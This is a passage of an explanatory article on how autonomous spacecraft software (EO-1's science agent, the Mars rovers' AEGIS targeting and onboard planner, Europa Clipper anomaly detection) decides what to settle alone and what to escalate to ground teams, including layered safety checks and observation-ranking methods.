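# Deciding when to escalate to distant humans: what autonomous spacecraft science teaches

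## Why distance forces a spacecraft to choose what it reports

A robotic spacecraft has no crew and is operated by radio. A ground team of engineers and scientists plans its work, sends it commands (the uplink) and studies the data it sends back (the downlink). The farther away the spacecraft is, the less this resembles remote control. By the time a picture from Mars reaches the team, the rover that took it may have driven on, and the team may not be able to send new instructions until the next day.

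Since the late 1990s, engineers, many of them at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, have therefore written software that makes some scientific decisions on board. Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, call this science autonomy, meaning that the software chooses which measurements to make or which completed ones to transmit. Their term excludes automatic navigation and automatic management of onboard systems, which are also common.

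Such software cannot settle everything, and nobody wants it to. It escalates the rest, meaning that it passes a decision, a warning or a piece of evidence to a person. Each escalation uses scarce radio time or staff hours, or displaces planned work, so designers have to decide in advance what justifies one. Designers of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task by taking many actions on their own, now face a similar decision, but spacecraft teams have been making it for longer and have published a good deal about the results.

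### Signal delay, contact windows and scripts

Even at the speed of light, radio signals take a long time to cross the solar system. *Enabling Onboard Detection of Events of Scientific Interest for the Europa Clipper* (Wagstaff, Doran and colleagues, 2019) gives the one-way travel time as up to 25 minutes for Mars and up to an hour for Jupiter. A better antenna can carry more data but cannot shorten this delay. A spacecraft that sends a question to Earth may therefore wait up to 50 minutes at Mars or two hours at Jupiter for an answer, plus the time people need to decide on one.

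For many missions, the wait between contacts is a bigger problem than the signal delay. A spacecraft can talk to Earth only during a contact window, a scheduled period in which a ground antenna can exchange data with it. *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, by Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, gives the figures for Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite that circled the Earth at a height of 705 kilometres. The signal delay at that height is a few thousandths of a second, but a satellite in such an orbit gets only about eight contacts a day of about ten minutes each. It is out of contact for the other 94% of the day, in gaps of almost three hours if the contacts are evenly spaced. Some deep-space missions make contact once a week, or once every several weeks. If something goes wrong on one of those just after a window closes, an hour of signal delay adds little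 to the days or weeks before the next contact.

Geometry reduces contact time further. Mars rotates, so a rover on its surface is out of sight of Earth for about 12 hours a day. Europa Clipper, a NASA probe on its way to Jupiter, spent its first months with its main dish pointed close to the Sun. *Europa Clipper* (Cangahuala, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe communicated mostly through fan-beam antennas during that period. It could point the dish at Earth without a time limit only from May 2025, when it was twice as far from the Sun as Earth is.

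Even when a spacecraft is in contact with Earth, the link can be very slow. Earth Observing-1 received commands at 2 kilobits per second. At that rate, 80 minutes of contact carries about 1.2 megabytes, less than a photograph from a modern phone. Sherwood and colleagues had to compress their software before sending it up, because the uncompressed version would have taken more than a week. In the other direction, the satellite's instruments produced between 13 and 48 gigabits of data per scene.

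Ground teams cope with all this by writing scripts, which are lists of timed commands: turn to this angle, switch on the camera, take the picture, store it, turn back. The team checks the list on Earth and sends it up in one go, and the spacecraft works through it alone. Wagstaff and colleagues call this approach very effective wherever the team can predict the spacecraft's position and surroundings. For example, after Europa Clipper separated from its rocket, it ran through a preset series of steps for a little over 140 minutes, steadying itself, finding the Sun and unfolding its solar array. The timing matched the engineers' predictions. Antennas on Earth picked up its signal within five minutes, but the ground team set up two-way communication only after the series had finished.

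A script is limited to what its writers foresaw. Wagstaff and colleagues list some events that script writers could not foresee in useful detail: dust devils on Mars, meteorite impacts, lightning on Saturn, and the plumes of icy matter that Saturn's moon Enceladus sprays into space. A script can schedule several hundred pictures of a place where a plume might appear, but it cannot move the one frame that caught a plume to the front of the queue or order a second look while the plume is still there. Something on board has to examine the pictures to make those decisions.

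### One day of a Mars rover

The drawback of waiting is easiest to see in a rover's working day. A Martian day, or sol, is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day. Francis and Estlin, who worked on targeting software for the rovers, describe a typical plan for Curiosity, the NASA rover in Gale Crater.

The ground team starts with images the rover took where it stopped on the previous sol. Scientists use them to choose rocks and decide which instruments to point at them. The rover makes these observations first, then drives to a new place, perhaps tens of metres away, and does more science there before the sol ends.

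That last period is awkward because nobody on Earth has seen the rover's new location yet. The rover takes pictures on arrival and sends them to an orbiter passing overhead, which has a bigger radio and more regular contact with Earth. The pictures reach the scientists only shortly before they begin planning the next sol. Until then, the rover can do only work that doesn't need precise aiming, such as taking wide panoramas, photographing the sky, or running analyses in its onboard laboratory.

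Curiosity's ChemCam instrument fires a laser at a rock up to 7 metres away, turns a spot less than a millimetre across into glowing plasma, and determines the rock's composition from the light. Some of its most interesting targets are mineral veins less than 5 millimetres wide. From 3 metres away, a 5-millimetre vein spans about a tenth of a degree, so guessing where to aim would not help much. A person or a program has to find the vein in an image first.

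| Part of the sol | What the rover does | What the ground team has seen of the place | Aimed measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drive | Measures rocks that scientists chose | Images from the previous sol | Yes |
| During the drive | Moves to a new place | At most a distant view | No |
| After the drive | Panoramas, sky pictures, laboratory work | Nothing from close up | Only if onboard software picks the targets |
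| Until the next plan arrives | Sends images and waits for commands | The first close images, late in the wait | None until new commands arrive |

The number of hours lost this way depends on the length of the drive. If the drive ends at two in the afternoon, Mars time, and the next plan starts at ten the following morning, the rover spends 20 hours in a place where no person can aim its instruments. Much of that is night, when cold and limited power would restrict the work anyway, so the loss is mostly the afternoon. But it recurs after every drive, and if the next plan sends the rover straight on, nobody ever measures the rocks at that stop.

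Curiosity's use of AEGIS gives a rough measure of what those afternoons are worth. The software finds rocks in the rover's own pictures and points ChemCam at the best of them. The team began using it routinely in May 2016. By March 2018, according to Francis and Estlin, it had produced measurements of over 130 targets, or about six a month, none of which ChemCam would have observed without it. Francis and Estlin helped build the system, and their count doesn't show how many targets led to discoveries. Still, the results sometimes reached Earth in time to help the team choose targets for the next sol, and several times the team followed up on chemistry found in targets the software had picked.

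When evidence reaches the ground late, a spacecraft may also have to backtrack. *Mars Guy Reports on Curiosity's Desert Roses, Perseverance Communications Issues* (David, November 2026) describes how the ground team ordered Curiosity to turn around for a second look at some odd rocks, possibly a Martian version of the gypsum crystals called desert roses. The rover had to retrace most of its tracks. A probe that flies past a moon at several kilometres per second usually cannot turn back.

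### Three kinds of escalation

A spacecraft can involve people by sending evidence worth seeing, asking for help, or stopping to wait. These options differ mainly in what the spacecraft does before anyone answers and what happens if nobody does.

Sending evidence is the mildest of these. The software marks an image or measurement as unusual or useful and moves it forward in the downlink queue, while the spacecraft continues with its plan. A false alarm, where the software flags something that didn't need attention, wastes some radio time and some of a scientist's effort. A miss, where it fails to flag something that did, can do more harm and is harder to notice, because the overlooked data may never leave the spacecraft.

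A spacecraft that needs help signals for contact, perhaps sooner than scheduled, and usually keeps working as well as it can. The contact takes antenna time that other missions also want, and it takes engineers away from other work. If no one answers, the fault behind the request may get worse.

Stopping to wait loses more science than any other option. The spacecraft drops its plan and enters safe mode, where it only keeps itself powered and in contact until the ground team sends instructions. If nobody answers, it does no science at all. Engineers accept this loss because a stopped spacecraft is unlikely to make its own situation worse.

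A fault on the Perseverance rover, described by Jspace News in *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026), shows how quickly a machine may have to make that choice. The rover's main relay radio normally sends the main computer regular pings to confirm that it is working, but on 30 October 2026 the pings stopped. After 25 missing pings, or about 100 seconds, the rover's fault protection (onboard software that detects faults and responds without waiting for Earth) turned off the radio, switched to the identical backup and put the rover into safe mode. Even when Mars is at its closest, a signal takes about three minutes to reach Earth, so the response was over before anyone there could have known about the problem.

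The diagnostic data then showed engineers a fault that the automatic response had not resolved, which was that the backup radio was transmitting at only about half its proper power. They stopped using both radios. That left the rover's direct link to Earth, which carries far less data than the relay through orbiters (up to 2 megabits per second). For those weeks, the team paused the instruments and cameras so that the direct link could carry diagnostic data instead of observations of Mars.

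Distance weakens escalation from the machine to a person, and it also weakens overrides, in which a person changes, stops or reverses what the machine has decided. A report from Mars can take 25 minutes to arrive, and the command that answers it can take another 25, so the rover's state may have been changing for 50 minutes by the time an override reaches it. With weekly contact, the gap can be a week.

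These limits lead to thin oversight, where people see only a small part of what a machine does, and often only afterwards. Sherwood and colleagues point out that a spacecraft can neither store nor transmit a full record of its condition. The onboard software therefore makes decisions with limited information, and the ground team runs the mission with even less.

### The main missions

Six NASA missions supply most of the evidence on how these decisions work in practice. Three are over and three are still running.

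NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technology and ended the mission in December 2001. In May 1999, an experimental program called Remote Agent planned and ran the spacecraft's activities for short periods. The mission also tried out a simple radio tone to signal to Earth how urgently the spacecraft needed contact.

Earth Observing-1, launched on 21 November 2000, was also a test mission, for instruments that photograph land. In January 2004 it began running the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software that looked for eruptions, floods and changes in ice and could reschedule the satellite's observations when it found them. NASA retired the satellite in March 2017.

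The rover Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004 and received AEGIS in 2009. The rover stopped communicating during a dust storm in June 2018, and NASA declared the mission over in February 2019. Curiosity, which landed in August 2012, was still driving and taking measurements in late 2026.

Perseverance landed in February 2021. On 11 October 2026, less than three weeks before its radio trouble began, it passed the record for the longest distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). On 8 December, NASA (2026) reported that the rover had returned to science, although engineers were still working on the fault. In the same notice, NASA announced the end of the Mars Odyssey orbiter, one of the four spacecraft that relayed data from the rovers, so fewer spacecraft can now relay their pictures to Earth.

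Europa Clipper launched on 14 October 2024 to study Jupiter's moon Europa, which probably has an ocean under its ice. The spacecraft's instruments can collect far more data than it can send home. It flew past Mars in March 2025 and past Earth on 3 December 2026, at a height of 3,228 kilometres (NASA, 2026). It is due at Jupiter in April 2030 and will then spend about four years flying past Europa repeatedly.

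## Deciding what the machine may settle alone

The teams behind these missions had to settle in advance which decisions the spacecraft could make alone and which belonged to people, because it is too late to do so once a rover has lost its line of sight to Earth for the night. They did this before launch or, on Earth Observing-1 and Curiosity, before sending new software to a spacecraft already in operation.

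Europe has a written standard on the subject, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025). ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations. NASA missions don't have to follow ECSS standards, but the definitions in this one fit those missions well.

### Four questions about each decision

Engineers word their rules for what a spacecraft may decide alone differently from mission to mission, but most of the rules are based on four questions. Can anyone undo the decision? Is the harm it could do limited? Would waiting do more harm than a mistake? Can the ground team state in advance what would make a decision good?

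The ECSS standard defines a mission-critical function as one that can permanently degrade the mission if it runs wrongly or at the wrong time. It requires that no command executed at the wrong moment can lose the mission. One way to meet this rule is to split a dangerous action into two independent commands, one to arm the device and one to fire it. A rover doesn't need such safeguards to postpone a photograph, because it can usually take the photograph the next day.

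Many irreversible decisions do little harm. A laser shot at an uninteresting rock wastes only some time and energy. Designers therefore try to limit the damage a decision can do. For example, ECSS requires that the power use of any given configuration be predictable, and that a spacecraft switching between units on its own finish within a known maximum time.

To judge the effects of waiting, designers need to know how long an interruption the mission can accept, how often an antenna will be available, and how long contact with the ground might be lost unexpectedly. For deep-space missions, the standard's typical figure is ten days of normal work without any contact, plus the longest period in which the Sun blocks the radio link. The standard also requires each mission to set a minimum number of hours for the ground to react, and the design must not depend on a faster response.

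Some criteria, such as "keep the telescope at least 13 degrees from the Sun", are easy to put into software. Scientists have to translate vaguer ones, like "find something important", into properties that a program can measure, such as the brightness or size of a rock. They will sometimes get this wrong, so ECSS requires that the ground team be able to read and change, by command, every parameter that the autonomous functions use.

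The answers can conflict. Firing an engine to enter orbit is irreversible, yet the spacecraft has to do it alone because waiting for people would lose the mission. However decisions are divided, ECSS lets people on the ground switch each autonomous function on or off individually. In normal operation, a function they have switched off stays off until they switch it on again. Under ECSS, failures that the onboard software cannot handle at one level also pass to the next level up, and the highest level is the ground team.

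### The European levels of autonomy

ECSS sorts the execution of normal operations into four levels, based on the functions on board. The right-hand column below shows what each level leaves to people.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Carries out commands as they arrive, with stored commands only for safety | Control normal operations in real time |
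| E2 | Works through a stored schedule of commands | Plan every action and its timing |
| E3 | Responds to events by running procedures stored on board | Write the procedures and choose which event starts which |
| E4 | Replans its work to meet goals | Set the goals and the limits |

E1 suits a satellite in near-constant contact but would not work at Jupiter. Most deep-space missions run on scripts, which are E2. Earth Observing-1's science software reached E4 because it could set a new goal when it detected an eruption and rebuild the satellite's schedule around that goal.

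The Mars rovers are harder to place, and giving a whole spacecraft a single level hides differences in what it decides for itself. Curiosity follows its script for most of a sol, and one step in that script runs AEGIS, the software that picks rocks for the laser. Perseverance's planner rearranges the day's work, which resembles E4, but people write the list of activities it works from.

The scale also measures how freely the machine replans, not how much damage it can do, since even an E2 script can fire a thruster. It covers only normal operations, so a spacecraft with a rigid E2 schedule may still have fault protection that shuts down equipment without human approval.

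### Earth Observing-1, layer by layer

In *The EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent*, Chien, Sherwood and colleagues describe how the satellite's software divided the work among parts that ran at very different speeds.

The Hyperion camera recorded a scene in 220 bands of visible and infrared light, and the science detectors then analyzed it. One searched for the infrared peaks of fresh lava, another compared bands to tell flooded land from dry, and another looked for cloud. Others compared the scene with an earlier one. None of them could command the satellite. When a detector found lava on Mount Etna, it requested another picture of Etna, and the planner decided whether and when to schedule it.

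However, if the detectors found no activity, the satellite did not send the picture down. When the detectors missed an eruption, scientists could therefore lose both the follow-up and the original evidence.

The planner, CASPER, combined these requests with the list of targets from the ground and produced a schedule that stayed within the satellite's modelled limits. This took tens of minutes. CASPER and the rest of the agent could use about 4 million instructions per second, compared with 2 to 3 billion for a desktop computer of the time. To save computation, the planner kept a rough plan for the week and worked out only the next day in detail. It might, for instance, schedule one photograph of a dry riverbed every 16 days and increase that to five when a flood arrived.

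Below CASPER, an executive program called SCL (Spacecraft Command Language) turned each planned activity into individual commands and reacted to events within seconds. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that SCL checked every command before sending it on, including whether the satellite was in the right state to accept it.

The satellite's own flight software was the lowest layer. It responded within a second and ran separate fault protection. SCL's commands entered the flight software at the same level as command sequences from the ground, so the new software could not bypass the old protections.

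#### Why the same check appears four times

An instrument that stays on too long overheats. Earth Observing-1 had four defences against this. The operations team checked that a switch-off command followed every switch-on command soon enough. CASPER could plan the two commands only as a pair, within the maximum separation. SCL monitored the time and switched the instrument off if it ran over. If these three defences failed, the flight software's fault protection shut the instrument down.

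The team guarded against sunlight entering an open instrument in the same way. Operators verified where the satellite would point while the instrument covers were open, CASPER scheduled turns only for times when the covers were closed, and SCL blocked any turn that began with them open. As a last resort, the flight software put the satellite into safe mode if it found the covers open while the satellite was pointing near the Sun.

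The checks were repeated because one layer could malfunction, and the satellite cost over 100 million dollars. But the four checks were not all independent. Chien and colleagues generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, which saved work and kept the two consistent, but also meant that a wrong limit in the model could end up in both. The flight software's fault protection and the human review gave better protection against that kind of mistake because neither came from the model.

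Spacecraft engineers could also read the limits more easily in a model than in program code, and the team could correct them by uploading a file and restarting the agent. Changing the code required patching the running software, which created more chances for error.

#### The second processor and the duties that stayed on the ground

Earth Observing-1 had two identical processors. One handled commands and data for the whole satellite, and the other belonged to the large data recorder. The team ran the agent on the recorder's processor so that a crash or a runaway calculation would not take down the main computer. This separation would not stop a well-formed but unwise command, so the agent needed the checks as well.

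People kept control of the satellite's orbit and momentum. (Satellites commonly turn by spinning internal wheels, which build up momentum that somebody has to unload.) The team probably left these jobs on the ground because orbit corrections use propellant that nobody can replace, and because both jobs are predictable enough to wait for the next contact. Ground staff also set the initial list of science targets.

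The ground team had little information with which to check the agent's work. During a contact, CASPER sent a report of only 248 bytes, covering whether the program was running properly, its last few changes to the plan, and the events that had prompted them. Stored reports from between contacts normally arrived 24 hours later, or within about four hours in an emergency. Detailed logs stayed on board unless an operator retrieved them manually. The team could investigate bad decisions afterwards but could not catch most of them in time, so the agent's limits had to be right beforehand. Chien and colleagues report that by April 2005 the agent had collected over 1,500 science images and the operations team was using it for everyday work.

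### How AEGIS avoids the rover and the Sun

AEGIS points ChemCam at rocks that fit the scientists' preferences, and a poor choice does very little harm. But if AEGIS could point ChemCam in any direction, it could also aim the laser at the rover or turn the telescope towards the Sun, and either could do permanent damage. The team therefore let AEGIS choose the rocks but prevented it from pointing ChemCam in dangerous directions.

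Some of the limits are built into AEGIS. *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2014) describes how AEGIS discards every candidate whose outline crosses the known position of the rover's body. The finished version also rejects targets too close to the rover or the Sun, since the Sun can be a problem even when the target is a rock on the ground. Francis and Estlin report that the team confirmed both checks on Curiosity's twin on Earth before uploading the software.

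ChemCam has its own safeguards against both hazards, according to Astronomy's *How does Mars rover Curiosity’s new AI system work?* The Sun rules are part of the rover's flight software and also apply to commands from people. *Operations approach for keeping the Mars Science Laboratory ChemCam instrument safe* (Peret, Gasnault and colleagues, 2023) describes these rules in detail.

How sunlight affects the instrument depends on where the telescope is focused. With the focus at about 2 metres, sunlight spreads out inside the instrument and heats it slowly. The mast may then follow the Sun for up to three minutes, which is sometimes necessary for other cameras on the mast. After that, the software blocks any movement that would end within 19.65 degrees of the Sun until the instrument has cooled for 15 minutes.

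At any other focus, sunlight can ruin the detectors or the optical fibre within seconds, so the Sun must stay more than 13 degrees from the centre of the telescope's view. Of those 13 degrees, 5 account for the instrument's sensitivity, 5 for possible error in the rover's estimate of its orientation, and 3 are a general margin. The software also rejects any direction that the Sun will cross in the next 24 hours.

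It then adds 4 degrees, in effect to give people time to respond if the mast breaks down while pointing at the sky. The Sun's path shifts only slightly from one sol to the next, so the ground team would have at least 16 sols to fix the mast before sunlight could enter the telescope.

These rules sometimes forbid safe pictures. The flight software has no map of the local hills, so it rejects a view of a hillside near the Sun's path even when the hill blocks the sunlight. The ground team can then mark out a "Terrain Cone", an area that it declares safe. The team can see the hill, so it makes sense for them to have the last word. But the cone suspends the onboard check, and Peret and colleagues warn that the team must use it with care.

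Perseverance has the same two safeguards for its newer laser instrument, SuperCam. The flight software would refuse a dangerous command, but Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024) explain in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance* that AEGIS still needs its own checks, because a refusal protects the hardware but loses the measurement. If AEGIS rules out unsafe rocks before choosing a target, the rover still gets its data.

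On Perseverance, AEGIS calculates the danger zone from the actual position of the arm and suspension. If the arm or the rover moves after AEGIS chooses a rock but before the measurement, the software drops the target because the laser's path may no longer be clear. If it finds no acceptable rock, it skips the measurement.

According to the AEGIS project page of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the software had selected 293 targets on Perseverance by 11 May 2026, and none of its actions had triggered the rover's own protections. That is a good record, but the true failure rate could still be about 1%, which is a reason to keep the flight software's checks in place, as the team has done.

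### Perseverance's onboard planner

AEGIS chooses what to measure. Perseverance's onboard planner has authority over something more mundane, the timetable.

Earlier Mars rovers followed a master sequence, with fixed times for waking, heating, working and sleeping. Planners could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they padded their estimates. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of Curiosity in which activities took on average 28% less time than allotted. The rover could do nothing useful with the leftover time.

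Perseverance's team instead sends a list of up to 100 activities with conditions attached. The planner takes them in order of priority, schedules each one at a time that meets its conditions, and never moves the ones it has already scheduled. This method misses some better schedules, but it needs less computation, and the rover's 133-megahertz processor also has to run other tasks. The planner runs again when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than planned, and at regular intervals.

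Between those runs, a companion program can start an activity early if the rover is idle, or hold it back if a motor is still too cold. If the delay is too long, the program cancels the activity's slot and the planner looks for another. The planner also schedules the rover's sleep and heating, but all the driving and science activities come from the team's list.

The ground team's conditions include:

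- the earliest and latest times at which an activity may run
- which activities must finish, or succeed, before another may start
- minimum and maximum battery charge, and the charge that must remain at the end of the plan
- a limit on peak power
- optional activities, which run only if resources are left over

The rules about order need the most thought, because they determine how far one failure spreads. In one test, activity C required A to succeed and B to finish. D required only that C had finished or had been dropped from the schedule, and E had the same requirement for D. A test engineer made A fail. The planner removed C and carried on with D and E, as intended. If D had required C to finish, the same failure would have stopped D as well. Either behaviour can be right. A photograph of the view after a drive may be worth taking even if the drive fell short, but an arm movement that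 depends on the rover's position may not be safe. The planner does not make this judgment, so people have to make it when they write the plan.

Parjan and Gaines describe tests of 154 requirements, during which engineers found 57 anomalies. The engineers resolved some by changing the software and the others by giving the operations team a new rule to follow. Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, where the planner had to work with another complicated system.

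The planner took over on 5 October 2023. One early drive went 70 metres farther than predicted and freed a sol for other work. However, about 20% of the energy the planner saved was wasted because the battery could not take more charge. A later release added optional activities, which let the rover use such energy on the same sol.

By 25 September 2025, according to Chien's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025), the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols, covering 11,864 activities, 17.4 kilometres of driving and eight rock cores, including Sapphire Canyon, which may preserve evidence of ancient microbial life. It had also built or revised its timetable 10,688 times, or about 16 times per sol. The team normally sends commands once per sol, so it could not have approved those revisions one by one.

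The team returned to the old method only once, in November 2023, when the Sun lay between Earth and Mars, and no anomaly forced that return.

Chien's group helped develop the planner, and most of these totals show what the rover did with the planner but not what it would have achieved with the old method. The figures for optional activities come closest to isolating the benefit. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the work that the team had scheduled directly. Chien expects a larger gain from avoiding sols that the rover would otherwise spend recharging, but gives no figure for it.

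## Ranking observations for human attention

When a Mars rover stops after a drive, its cameras may show ten or more rocks, but it usually has time to measure only one or two. Radio capacity limits Europa Clipper in a similar way. Wagstaff and colleagues expect it to send back only three to eight images from its infrared spectrometer after each flyby of Europa. In both cases, software can rank the candidates so that people see the best ones first.

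Software can rank observations by how well they match criteria that engineers supply, such as "large pale rocks" or the spectrum of a particular mineral. It can also use novelty detection, which scores an observation by how much it differs from the others, so no one has to specify in advance what to look for. AEGIS, the targeting software on the Mars rovers, uses criteria. Researchers at JPL have tested novelty detection for the rovers and Europa Clipper.

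### How AEGIS ranks rocks

AEGIS starts with a photograph called the source image, usually from the rover's navigation cameras. The ground team decides beforehand where the cameras will point, which limits AEGIS's choice to one patch of ground that the team has not seen.

A program called Rockster then looks for the outlines of rocks. According to Estlin and colleagues, it measures the change in brightness from pixel to pixel and links the sharpest changes into lines. Many of these lines do not follow the edge of a rock. The horizon produces a strong line, and the texture of a rock's surface can produce one too. Rockster therefore cuts the lines into gently curving fragments, joins fragments whose ends lie close together, and regroups them into closed outlines. The team normally sets it to miss some rocks in return for fewer false outlines, because each false outline can waste a laser measurement.

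For every outline, AEGIS calculates a list of properties:

- average brightness, and how much the brightness varies, which is a rough guide to texture
- area, and the largest circle that fits inside the outline
- elongation, from the ellipse that fits the outline best
- ruggedness, which is the square of the perimeter divided by the area (about 12.6 for a circle, 16 for a square, and more for a jagged shape)
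- distance and direction from the rover

Filters then remove rocks that are too small or more than 7 metres away, along with any that fail the safety checks. AEGIS gives each remaining rock a score:

f = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ

Each x is a measured property. Scientists set α to 1 if they want a high value and −1 if they want a low one, and they set β between 0 and 1 to show how much the property matters.

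Suppose the scientists want large, bright rocks, and each rock is scored from 0 to 1 on both properties. One rock scores 0.9 for size and 0.3 for brightness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. If both weights are 1, the brighter rock ranks first, with a total of 1.3 against 1.2. If the scientists halve the weight on brightness, the larger rock ranks first, with 1.05 against 0.9. The ranking is easy to predict and explain, and the team can change the weights every time it uses AEGIS.

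This formula always favours an extreme, such as the largest or the darkest rock. Writing in 2018 about the version in use on Curiosity, Francis and Estlin describe a ranking by similarity to an ideal set of values, which would also let scientists ask for intermediate values. They call the full collection of settings a scene profile.

None of these properties is chemical. Brightness can hint at what a rock contains, but it also depends on shadows and the angle of the Sun. The profile therefore selects rocks that look like the ones scientists want to measure, and only the laser can show what they are made of.

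### AEGIS's record on Mars

Before Curiosity used AEGIS, the team sometimes had the rover fire its laser at a preset angle after a drive, without knowing what was there. "Half the time it would just hit soil," said Raymond Francis, one of AEGIS's developers, in NASA JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*.

According to NASA JPL, which cites a 2017 paper by Francis and co-authors, AEGIS chose scientists' preferred material more than 93% of the time in its first year. Blind targeting would have hit it about 24% of the time. The first-year figure comes from 54 uses between 13 May 2016 and 7 April 2017, according to Space.com's *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*. If each use counts as one trial, the true rate could plausibly be from the low 80s to the high 90s.

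In a longer record covering roughly the first four years, AEGIS chose preferred material more than 86% of the time, compared with less than 20% for blind targeting. It hit rock of some kind more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 40%. The expected rate for blind targeting also fell after the first year, so the rover may have reached ground with less of the preferred material.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, write that claims about machines making scientific decisions need an explicit objective and a meaningful baseline. AEGIS has both. Its baseline, blind targeting, was the realistic alternative after a drive, but it is easy to beat. A harder test would compare AEGIS with scientists choosing from the same images, which the published percentages don't do.

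Curiosity's average rate of laser measurement also rose about 22% after the team introduced AEGIS, from 255 to 311 shots per sol. One of the additional targets had the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had ever measured, and another was unusually rich in phosphorus, manganese and iron. The team followed up on both. AEGIS could not have selected either rock for its chemistry, so these discoveries probably had more to do with the number of rocks measured than with how AEGIS ranked them.

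On Perseverance, AEGIS has chosen targets for the SuperCam laser since May 2022. Its default profile favours pale outcrop, because bedrock there is usually lighter than the loose material around it. Francis and colleagues give no success rate to compare with Curiosity's, but they describe how the ranking goes wrong. If a scene has no outcrop, AEGIS commonly picks a loose rock. If the loose rocks are few, small or dark, it sometimes picks a pale patch of soil between them that Rockster has mistakenly outlined. It picks soil in a small minority of cases, more often where the soil looks rough and Rockster finds more edges to join.

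AEGIS occasionally picks nothing. One drive ended with the rover tilted on a slope and the camera facing west, so the Sun was in the source image. Rockster found very few targets, and the filters rejected all of them because the distance estimates were poor. The team avoided a repeat by pointing the camera away from the west on later sols of that campaign.

AEGIS now chooses a large share of the targets for Perseverance's SuperCam. In 2024, the rover drove 2.44 kilometres in 83 sols, and SuperCam measured 112 targets with its laser on the way. AEGIS chose half of them, and people chose the rest. In 12 of the 48 plans for that period, AEGIS chose every target.

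These measurements can also save people work. NASA JPL describes one case in which data from AEGIS's targets showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the rover drove on without spending time on a sample.

### Scoring novelty in a spectrum

A scene profile is useful when scientists know roughly what they want. They know much less about Europa's surface. Wagstaff, Blaney and colleagues suggest in *Spectral Anomaly Detection for the Mapping Imaging Spectrometer for Europa (MISE)* that the greatest value in exploring a new world may come from detecting the unexpected.

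MISE, Europa Clipper's infrared spectrometer, takes images of 320 by 300 pixels and records each pixel's brightness at 480 wavelengths, or bands. These 480 numbers form the pixel's spectrum. Different substances absorb different wavelengths, so the spectrum reveals the surface material. In the formulas below, x is the spectrum of one pixel.

#### RX, DEMUD and the matched filter

The RX detector, which takes its name from Irving Reed and Xiaoli Yu, compares each pixel with the whole scene:

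RX score = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The average spectrum of the scene is μ. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each band normally varies and which bands tend to vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, means a small deviation in a band that rarely changes can outweigh a large one in a band that changes often. RX calculates all the scores once and does not update them.

DEMUD, which Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Guiding Scientific Discovery with Explanations using DEMUD*, scores every remaining pixel again after each choice. Its name stands for Discovery through Eigenbasis Modeling of Uninteresting Data, where "uninteresting" includes anything the user has already seen. The score is

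DEMUD score = ‖x − (UUᵀ(x − μ) + μ)‖

The matrix U contains the k directions in which the modelled spectra vary most, and the part in the outer brackets is the model's closest match to x using those directions. The score is the error in this match, and a large error means that the pixel contains something the model does not cover.

DEMUD makes its first choice using a model of the whole data set. It then discards that model and builds a new one from the chosen item alone. It adds each later choice to the new model, so μ is the average of the items chosen so far, and items similar to those already chosen score lower.

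The matched filter looks for a mineral whose spectrum, s, people have supplied:

Matched filter score = sᵀΣ⁻¹x / √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

A high score means the pixel resembles the mineral, after allowing for normal variation in the scene. Like AEGIS, the method ranks by criteria and cannot look for a mineral that nobody has specified.

#### Four pixels and three rankings

An example scene has about a thousand pixels and two bands. On average, the pixels reflect 50% of the light in band 1 and 30% in band 2, with standard deviations of 10 percentage points and 1 percentage point, respectively. The bands vary independently. The table compares four of the pixels. A and B are almost identical, and C is odd in a different way. DEMUD uses one direction (k = 1), and the matched filter uses A's spectrum as s.

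| Pixel | Band 1, band 2 (%) | RX | DEMUD, round 1 | DEMUD, round 2 | DEMUD, round 3 | Matched filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 36 | 36 | 6.0 | already chosen | already chosen | 36.3 |
| B | 50, 35 | 25 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.4 |
| C | 90, 30 | 16 | 0 | 40.4 | already chosen | 31.0 |
| Ordinary ice | 45, 30 | 0.25 | 0 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 30.3 |

Because the bands vary independently, the RX score is the sum of the squared distances from the average in each band, measured in standard deviations. A is 6 standard deviations from the average in band 2 and exactly average in band 1, so its score is 36. C is 40 points from the average in band 1, but that is only 4 standard deviations, so its score is 16.

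DEMUD also begins with A. The scene varies most in band 1, so a model with one direction reproduces band 1 perfectly, and the only error is the deviation in band 2. After DEMUD chooses A, its next model contains only that spectrum, so the error is the distance from A. This distance is √(40² + 6²), or 40.4, for C and 1 for B, so DEMUD chooses C. The third model covers the line between A and C, and B lies so close to that line that even ordinary ice now ranks above it.

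If the spacecraft has room for two pixels, RX sends A and B, and DEMUD sends A and C. DEMUD's choice covers more kinds of material, as its designers intended. But B is also useful, because a second pixel with the same spectrum would help scientists tell whether A was an instrument glitch. Similarly, Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* that for every observation with a strong sign of life, scientists would need many more to characterize it and rule out other explanations. A ranking that always avoids repeats would hold back those extra observations.

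#### DEMUD's first tests

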